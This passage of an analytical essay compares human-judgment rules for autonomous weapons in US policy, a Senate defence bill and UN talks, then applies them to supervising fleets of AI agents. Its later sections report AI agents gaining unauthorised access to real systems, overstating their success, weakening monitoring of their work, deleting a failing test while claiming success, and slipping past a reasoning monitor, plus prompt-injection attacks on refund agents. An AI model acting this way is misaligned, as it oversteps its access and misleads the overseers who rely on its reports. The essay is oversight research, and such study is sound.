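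If the official's statement were literally true, the senior review would apply to almost no weapons, since it exempts those that can attack only targets an operator has selected. The Pentagon would also have given up very little by accepting Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons, though it might still have objected to giving any supplier a veto. Its refusal suggests it wanted to keep the option the statement seemed to rule out.

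### What the Senate committee would put into law

Meanwhile, Congress was working on its own version of the standard. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced most of the language on autonomous weapons two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

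The draft also takes a good deal from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Kelly's amendment is meant to ensure "ultimate human responsibility" and to keep authority over lethal force with people (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

According to Liang, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and would also codify the senior review. It then lists what a system must have:

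- supervision by human operators
- a method of intervening or terminating
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The first three could change American policy considerably. Under the 2023 directive, officials can approve a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, such as Horowitz's example of a missile that cannot be recalled because of jamming. Read strictly, the Senate's list would forbid that missile, because its operator could neither supervise nor stop it. On a looser reading, a timer that makes the missile destroy itself might count as a method of termination, but it would not provide supervision or manual control. If Congress means to allow such weapons, it should say so, since otherwise the department's lawyers will decide whether they are allowed.

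| | 2023 directive | NSPM-11 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels", which the text does not define | Not mentioned | Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels", still without details |
| Stopping a weapon | It must finish within its intended time and area, break off or ask for input; an operator must be able to intervene only in supervised weapons | People must be able to monitor systems and take corrective action | Systems must allow supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control |
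| Testing | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt | Rigorous testing, but without unnecessary barriers to deployment | Similar tests, with the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for them |
| Senior review | Two approvals, unless a weapon is exempt or has a waiver | Not mentioned | Becomes a legal requirement |

After a mistake, investigators could use the records to find out what a weapon detected and why it classified a bus as a tank, which would help them work out who should be held responsible for the attack. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses may be the most valuable part, because they are usually more common than accidents. If a supervisor stops a drone just before it attacks a tractor, every other unit using that drone needs to know.

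The repository could also make "appropriate" less vague by building up a record of actual cases, which the directive has lacked. But outsiders would gain little if the department classified most of the entries.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for the testing, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If that leaves few people to run the tests, a legal duty to test weapons against clever adversaries would achieve little.

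The draft goes further than the directive on two other points. NOTUS reported that it would require "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks, which would extend the standard to decision-support systems. It would also ban the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. AI could still help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill. The person making the final decision to launch might therefore rely on a target list that software had produced.

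### What the draft leaves open

Neither the draft nor the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" settles how much human judgment is appropriate. A commander can be ultimately responsible by rank without knowing enough about a weapon to be fairly blamed for what it does. Richard Moyes raised this problem about the UN principles in 2019.

Suppose a commander releases the tank-hunting drone for ten hours over 40 square kilometres, where it can be expected to attack 20 civilian vehicles by mistake. A supervisor watches on a screen with a working stop button, the drone records why it chose each target, and the commander signs for the mission. This release could have every feature on the Senate's list. The draft also requires compliance with the law of war, which would very probably forbid the attack, but that law already applies. The supervisor might well stop the drone after the first few mistakes,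 but the list would not have stopped the commander from launching it.

Liang does not describe any requirement for officials to set numerical limits on an approved weapon. Congress could add one without choosing the numbers itself, by requiring each approval to state the maximum area, running time and number of strikes that officials allow.

### Law or policy

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 text, is less worried about the new directive than Gallego is. He told NOTUS that the current version was designed to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons. But he also supports legislation that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions about the use of force.

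His two positions are compatible. Soldiers have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might turn on them, so a looser directive would not necessarily lead the military to field many unreliable weapons. But a secretary or president can have the directive rewritten, whereas a statute would remain in force after they left office. Military self-interest is also a limited safeguard. The Army became very confident in the Patriot's automatic mode after 1991, even though its own crews and allied pilots had the most to lose from a mistake. Civilians in an enemy country have even less influence over what the military considers reliable enough.

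Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave NOTUS the main reason for caution. He expects new inventions to make any policy outdated within about six months, and he wants the United States to be able to respond to whatever its adversaries introduce. Congress usually takes longer than that to correct a law. A rule requiring every weapon to have a working radio link to its operator, for instance, might protect civilians in most places but leave American forces unable to use their weapons against an enemy that jams every link.

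This is a good objection to the Senate's list of required features, at least on a strict reading, but a much weaker one to the rest of the draft. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is about as flexible as a legal standard can be, and requirements to keep records, report accidents and hold a review do not depend on any particular technology. Those requirements are more useful when a technology is new, because people have less experience with it.

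The House preferred to leave more to the Pentagon. On 5 June, the day Trump signed NSPM-11, its Armed Services Committee approved a shorter, less detailed text that requires the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. If Congress had chosen only that version, it would have added little to what the president had already ordered, though a later president could not have withdrawn the requirement without Congress.

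*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee. That month the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the final law.

The House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the two chambers seemed to have different plans, with the House preparing to take up the bill by itself and the Senate wanting to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government after 11 December. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so this one will probably become law in some form. Smith's article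 mainly covers the Space Force and doesn't mention the clauses on human judgment. The June draft is therefore good evidence of what the Senate committee wanted, but not of what Congress will enact.

### A command that would both buy and fight

A reorganisation could change who applies the standard, regardless of its wording. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. He said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Decisions and money would also move closer to frontline units.

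The directive mostly makes the armed services responsible for developing and testing weapons, and combatant commanders responsible for using them. A command that did both could correct faults faster, because the people who saw a drone fail would work with those who could fix it. But it would also be less impartial about its own weapons. If an update changed how a drone chose its targets, the command that needed the drone next week might also have to decide whether to send it back for a new senior review.

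Vincent reports no change to that review, so three officials outside the command would still have to approve any weapon that was not exempt. But a command that both develops and uses weapons will supply much of the evidence those officials rely on, and it will decide how to use any discretion their approval leaves it.

Congress has some influence over this because a new combatant command needs a statute. The Senate committee's June draft had already proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but it would employ its forces through the other combatant commands. An internal memorandum of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the new command to begin operating and gives its planners until the end of 2026 to discuss its powers with Congress. If no legislation follows, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to *Internal Pentagon memo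 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

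## The United Nations negotiations, 2023 to 2026

Decisions by the Pentagon and Congress will bind only the United States. Since 2014, governments have been trying to agree on wider rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members endorsed the eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members asked the CCW's expert group to draft the elements of an agreement. The group finished in September 2026 with a text that calls for both control and human judgment. In November the members agreed to work on an agreement until 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

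### A forum where one country can refuse

The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that this tends to limit agreements to what the least willing parties will accept. But whatever the parties do adopt has the consent of the United States, Russia and China.

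The 2023 mandate required the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The word "instrument" could mean a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so everyone could accept it. That year the experts had already agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. They then met for 30 days over three years, chaired by a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he kept revising.

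The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but it cannot change the convention or give orders to its members. In 2025 an Assembly resolution called on them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states backed it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a separate resolution on military AI that year, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the new resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

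### How "judgment" and "control" came to stand together

The United States had said at the talks in 2016 that it preferred "judgment" to "control", and the drafts went through several wordings meant to satisfy both sides. The July 2024 version called for "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", as quoted in Article 36 (2024). "Involvement" is a very weak requirement, since anyone who switches a weapon on is involved. By November, "control" had replaced "involvement", and according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, this draft would have prohibited weapons that operated without context-appropriate human control and judgement.

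In 2025 the chair reversed the order to "judgment and control". In September 2026 the phrase became "control and human judgment", so "human" now describes only judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

"Context-appropriate" has much the same effect as "appropriate levels" in the American directive, because it lets the required amount of human judgment and control vary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If they can, system-level control satisfies the phrase, which is then hard to distinguish from the American standard. Türkiye put this reading on the record just before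 the group adopted its report, saying that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. Nobody took the floor to disagree, according to the United Nations transcript, though silence late in a negotiation is weak evidence of agreement.

Campaigners had also become less attached to their own wording. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026), Human Rights Watch called for a ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control "or context-appropriate human judgment and control", and said the exact term mattered less. It was more concerned that the latest draft directed states to ensure such control without clearly banning weapons that lacked it.

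### The clauses of the December draft

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has two tiers. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it lists five measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgment and control.

| Measure, in the draft's order | Nearest rule in the 2023 US directive | Control over each attack? |
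|---|---|---|
| A. A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations, especially the effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets | Similar: legal reviews, and a duty to use weapons lawfully | Possibly, but the draft does not say when or how often the person must do this |
| B. Effects that people can anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Similar for duration and area; no general limit on the number of engagements | No |
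| C. No significant change to the mission by the system without human intervention, including through learning during use | Partly similar: new tests if learning changes how the system operates | No |
| D. Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Partly similar: operators must be able to stop supervised weapons, and others must break off or ask for input if they cannot keep to their limits | No |
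| E. A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | Similar for the area; otherwise left to the law of war | No |

Clause B refers to "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously", so the draft assumes that a weapon may attack several times without a new human decision. Clause A comes closest to requiring control over each attack. A government could read it as requiring a new legal assessment for every target, but a commander who made one careful assessment before launch could also claim to have complied. Clause D does not guarantee that a person can intervene, because a missile with a self-destruct timer would satisfy it.

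The draft's other provisions are even closer to the directive. They call for legal reviews, realistic testing, trained operators and understandable interfaces, partly to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". The draft goes beyond the directive by calling on states to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The limit on engagements is probably the most useful addition, but the draft contains no numbers. A commander could restrict the imagined tank-hunting drone to tanks, an area of 40 square kilometres, ten hours and 30 strikes. That would set every kind of limit in clause B, but the drone could still be expected to attack nearly 20 civilian vehicles by mistake. Only the law of war would forbid releasing the drone on these terms, as under American policy.

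### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The final version also mentions a "specific group of targets". Before the group adopted that version, the chair explained that the phrase covers targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If the system picks its targets from a general class, it counts as autonomous.

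This is almost exactly how the American directive separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, so the same difficulty arises when a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

The definition would not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender. To address people who approve everything, the July 2024 draft extended the definition to weapon systems "that require only nominal human input after activation". This would probably have covered a weapon whose operator presses a button whenever a light comes on, though not a separate program that only recommends targets. The December 2025 draft does not include this extension.

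### What disappeared in September

The chair circulated a draft of the final report in July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft's elements a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations and urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control. The draft also required the weapons' functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch had complained in January that the chair had deleted similar language, which had evidently been restored by July.

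On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a revision. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Several delegations, including Canada and South Korea, were ready to accept the revised text. Switzerland warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. The American delegate praised the revision's balance and said that the remaining work was mainly to state the law accurately, which he called "a technical exercise". The chair sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal session that evening.

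The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date was still 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text no longer referred to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. The legal framework now covered only the law of war instead of international law as a whole. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

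Other evidence supports this. Two diplomatic sources told the journalist Le Poidevin that those two countries had proposed late changes and deletions. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria later complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

Three weeks later, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), The Washington Post reported more specifically that the American and Russian delegations had removed a requirement for people to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The Post cited documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account and adds that neither government responded to the newspaper's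 questions.

This claim is harder to confirm than the others. The December draft has no clause requiring a person to verify each target. The ICRC did not mention one in August when it listed the parts of the July draft that states had to keep, and Human Rights Watch did not list one among the deletions two days after the talks ended. Such a clause would also have been odd because, read literally, it would have banned most uses of the weapons the text covers, which by definition select and engage targets without an operator's intervention.

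The Post was most likely describing some version of clause A, under which a human would assess the legal effects of how a weapon identifies and selects targets. Alternatively, delegates may have added a stricter clause during 2026 that was later removed. Comparing the July and 3 September drafts with the final report line by line would settle the question. The UN's disarmament office lists all of these documents on its meeting page (UNODA, 2026). So far, there is good evidence that the United States and Russia weakened the text, but not that they removed a rule requiring approval for each action.

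The final report kept some of the human-control section, including the statement that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment. Türkiye's statement shows that a clause on mission parameters also remained on the last day, since Türkiye wanted it understood that a weapon could act autonomously within parameters a person had authorised.

### The agreement of 21 November

The expert group left the next step to the convention's review conference in November. By then 76 states wanted negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year.

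The conference ran through its last night until almost five on Saturday morning, when talks on a treaty mandate collapsed over Russian objections, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference instead adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. The work is due to finish by 2028.

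Accounts differ on how much the United States was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both countries. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. Both countries favoured national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. Russia seems to have been the main obstacle on the last night, but the United States would probably have opposed a treaty too.

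The press described the result both as a collapse and as a path towards a pact. The new mandate is a modest advance on the old one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could also view it negatively. Any of the 128 parties can still reject the outcome in 2028, whether over its content or because it would be binding.

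### A clear rule or one that major powers will sign

Supporters of a treaty want a rule that investigators can check against a weapon's records after an accident. Fixed limits on the weapon's operating time, area and number of strikes would allow this, but a phrase like "appropriate judgment" would not. Austria also warned that without legal clarity, "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A government can also rewrite its own policy far more easily than a treaty.

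Verification is the weak point, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell from the outside what a drone's software will do. Anduril's Altius, for example, could belong to any of three American categories depending on its settings and orders. Investigators would need records, and a military accused of breaking the rule would usually hold them. The loss of traceability from the September text is therefore more serious than it may sound.

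The best argument for a flexible rule is that countries with the weapons might accept it. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the states reluctant to accept binding rules include those that already have the technology. A strict treaty without them would mostly restrict countries that were not going to build such weapons. A flexible text could give all states a common definition and common expectations about testing, training and limits, without forbidding a ship's crew to use automatic defences. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. That is close to the American position, although the United States avoids the word "control". The similarity suggests that the choice between "judgment" and "control" matters less than who decides how much human involvement is enough.

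The United States had already tried an even more flexible approach outside the UN. In November 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which contains voluntary commitments with no legal force. A year later, the Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states. Governments could join without Russia's agreement, but the declaration sets no penalty for breaking the commitments.

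More recent events weaken the argument that flexibility wins signatures. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed. The 2023 declaration also seems to have lost momentum, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the declaration's work helping other countries build expertise as "previously done".

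Still, the United States and Russia joined the consensus in September on a text that calls for control and human judgment. They may be more willing to accept such language in a forum where they can edit and veto it. Countries that want a stricter rule can negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would be unlikely to join a stricter one on autonomous weapons.

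## Applying the contrast to civilian AI agent fleets, 2025 and 2026

Suppose a company has 200 AI agents, and each proposes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as paying a refund or closing an account, for a total of 6,000. A supervisor who spends 20 seconds on each action, as one Israeli officer reported doing with suspected fighters in Gaza, can check 180 an hour, or 3%. Checking them all would take 34 people working without a break. If a proper check takes two minutes, the company needs 200 people, one for each agent.

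These agents form an agent fleet, meaning many AI agents working for one organisation at the same time under one or a few human supervisors. A company that won't pay for 34 reviewers has to choose which actions a person will approve and find another way to control the rest. The US military faces much the same choice between per-action approval and system-level control. But the companies and researchers that have studied how people supervise agents were not writing about weapons, so any lesson from the directive for agent fleets is an inference.

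### How people supervise coding agents

The best data concern coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work with it for an average of 20 hours a week, according to the company's economic research.

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback as "approval fatigue", meaning that after enough clicks, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

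Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings are better evidence that many had given up per-action approval before Anthropic stopped making it the default. About 62% of users had at some point either turned off the requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

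As users gain experience with an AI agent, they tend to let it do more without their approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, suggests that part of the change comes from users adjusting the settings to their preferences once they know the product. According to Blockchain News's report on the study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that some let it work for more than 40 minutes at a time.

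In weapons terms, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. This may be a better use of their attention, but the interruptions are weak evidence that it is. Someone who approves every step can refuse one rather than interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start.

Watching one agent is also much easier than watching 200. If the supervisor had to interrupt the fleet's 6,000 hourly actions at the experienced users' rate, they would step in 540 times an hour, or about once every seven seconds.

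Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, but only 3% of its individual requests for approval. Plans may give people more to disagree about, and someone can reject one as a matter of taste without having noticed any danger. Still, the difference suggests that a supervisor might do more good by reviewing the rules for a thousand refunds than by glancing at each refund.

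### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also compared human approval with an automated check. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and once in each session it replaced the text of an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

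The automated check is a classifier, a program that examines each action before it happens and blocks those it rates too risky. It stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six that it allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have stopped only six more commands, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%.

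Anthropic sells the product and has reason to want people to let it run longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. The commands were also blatant, and the classifier might do worse on subtle ones. When the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, it missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

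Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the setting themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

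Even with these reservations, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low. The West Point cadets were much better at resisting an AI's wrong advice, but identifying aircraft was their only task, while the testers were trying to write software and the requests kept interrupting them. Someone who supervises a fleet alongside other duties is probably more like the testers.

On 14 August Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

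### Two approvals for a refund fleet

Suppose the 200 agents answer customer messages for an online shop. Of their 6,000 actions an hour, 2,000 are refunds averaging $30 and totaling $60,000. The rest are refusals, replacement orders and account changes. The company could take this fleet through the steps the directive prescribes for a new weapon, starting with one approval before anyone builds it and another before release.

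For the first approval, the heads of customer service, security and the legal department would decide what the fleet is for and which tools its agents will have, and any of them could refuse. Their most useful decision may be which tools to leave out. An agent that handles refunds has to read orders and return money to the card used for the purchase, but it doesn't have to change bank details or browse the web. If engineers never connect it to tools for those tasks, no supervisor has to watch for their misuse. The Harpy's users limit it in a similar way when they choose which radars to put in its library.

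Before the second approval, engineers would test the agents on old cases for which staff know the right answer, and then against people trying to cheat. Some customers will lie about missing parcels, and some will hide instructions to the agent in their messages, an attack called prompt injection.

Such attacks can work even on recent models. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 attempts on each model in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic. None succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older Claude model, so these results don't show what would happen if attackers adapted to the newer ones. Like the military, a shop needs to test against people who adapt. A customer who finds a sentence that produces a refund will use it again, and may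 post it online.

The approvers should also ask who designed the tests and what the tests left out. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and that good evaluations are hard to build.

A shop can also start with a few agents serving real customers, which is rarely possible with a weapon. Ten agents would propose about 100 refunds an hour, and four employees could spend two minutes on each before approving the payment. After a few weeks, the approvers would know how often the agents were wrong and could decide whether to release the other 190. Per-action approval is much more reasonable as a temporary test like this than as a permanent check on 6,000 actions an hour.

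### Limits that don't depend on the agents

The second approval should state the fleet's operating limits in numbers. These are invented examples:

| Limit | Value | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One refund | $100 | The agent asks a supervisor |
| Refunds to one customer | Two in 30 days | The agent asks a supervisor |
| Destination | The card that paid for the order | The payment system rejects any other |
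| All refunds by the fleet | $75,000 in any hour | Refunds stop until a supervisor restarts them |
| Length of the approval | 90 days | The fleet stops unless the approvers renew it |

Like a cap on the number of strikes, the fleet's hourly limit holds even if the company has badly underestimated the error rate. Suppose a faulty update makes the payment software send ten times the correct amount. The agents still request $30 on average, so the $100 limit on their requests blocks almost none of them, but the fleet is paying out $10,000 a minute. An hourly limit on the money leaving the company's account would stop the refunds in less than eight minutes.

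It therefore matters where engineers put the limit. An instruction to the agents is the weakest place, because the agents may misread it or it may be factually wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions didn't say which systems were part of the exercise, and they said Claude had no internet access when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic also blames the models' reckless behaviour, but believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

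When an agent reaches a limit, it should stop or ask, as a weapon must under the directive. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. This directs the user's attention to the sessions in which something seems to be wrong.

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For refunds, the safe choice is to wait, because a delay of a few hours is usually acceptable to the customer, unlike in missile defense.

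Requests can pile up, though. If a postal strike delayed thousands of parcels, the supervisor might find 900 requests waiting and approve them all to clear the queue. A limit on the queue would help. Once, say, 30 requests were waiting, the company would have to assign more people or tell customers to expect a delay.

### Changes, records and the supervisor

The shop would have to retest the fleet whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the tools. Changes to the tools are easy to overlook. For example, if engineers let the agents issue gift vouchers, the limit on card refunds would no longer cover everything the fleet could give away. As with weapons, the shop should compare the changed fleet with the version the approvers saw.

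Some changes will come from outside the company using the agent. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August, it changed both what the agent could do alone and how people supervised it. It kept the existing setting for users who had chosen it themselves, but said that those who had chosen another default might be asked to switch. The change may well have made most users safer. But a company that had approved Claude Code on the understanding that a person would see every command would have needed to review that approval.

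For monitoring, the Department of Defense requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. A shop should likewise rely on records from its payment system, because agents' own reports can be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research group Transluce, used a language model to judge transcripts of 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% and seriously weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission in 1.9%. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the whole set.

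Both figures were far lower in Transluce's own sessions, at 0.1% and 0.0%. With a difference this large, a company can't safely assume that a rate measured on somebody else's agents applies to its own. If each of the 200 agents finished one session a day, they would produce between three and four serious overstatements daily at a rate of 1.8%, but only about one every five working days at 0.1%.

Reading the agents' reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for outside records either. Anthropic tested whether a newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught its cybersecurity incidents, and found that it would have missed one. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this.

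The supervisor needs time to review the records. Suppose that 1% of refunds, or 20 an hour, exceed the $100 limit and need approval. At two minutes each, these approvals take 40 minutes of every hour, which leaves time to check ten completed refunds an hour, or 80 in an eight-hour day. If 1% of the fleet's refunds are wrong, the supervisor has about a 55% chance of finding at least one that day and a 98% chance over five days. Random checks like these can reveal a persistent problem within a week, but they are too slow to catch a sudden fault, so the company still needs the hourly limit.

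The checks should include refusals. A fleet that refused every request would never reach a spending limit, so it would look extremely safe to anyone who monitored only spending.

Training would cover what the agents tend to get wrong, how to stop one agent or all 200, and how to tell from the screen which of them are acting without approval. The tactical director whose order led to the loss of an F/A-18 in 2003 didn't realise that the batteries were in automatic mode. The shop could also use the method of Anthropic's experiment and slip a few false requests into the queue each week, with no money attached. If the supervisor approved most of them, the shop would know that this approval step gave it little protection.

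### A team in which nobody checks the whole

The directive's reviewers are named officials, and somebody at the shop should likewise answer for the fleet. Research on teams of AI agents gives another reason to make responsibility explicit. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model, and found that the teams usually paid less attention to safety.

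In one of their tasks, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating just 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100 would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

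Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't tell how its fleet will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

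Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coding agents mostly kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous mistakes, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and attempted a fix.

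That is good evidence for the explanation but not proof. The researchers had another AI model identify these behaviours in the transcripts. They told it beforehand how each run had turned out, although they also made it quote evidence. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by 32 points over the ordinary team. A safety lead without the specification added 26 points, but less consistently from model to model. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies'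 agents may respond differently.

Refund agents don't build one product together, so they may have fewer opportunities to leave problems to one another. But they could have a similar blind spot. If 500 accounts controlled by one group of fraudsters each claim $40 for a missing parcel, every claim may look reasonable to the agent that handles it. A human supervisor who approves claims one at a time could miss the pattern too, so someone has to review the fleet's refunds together.

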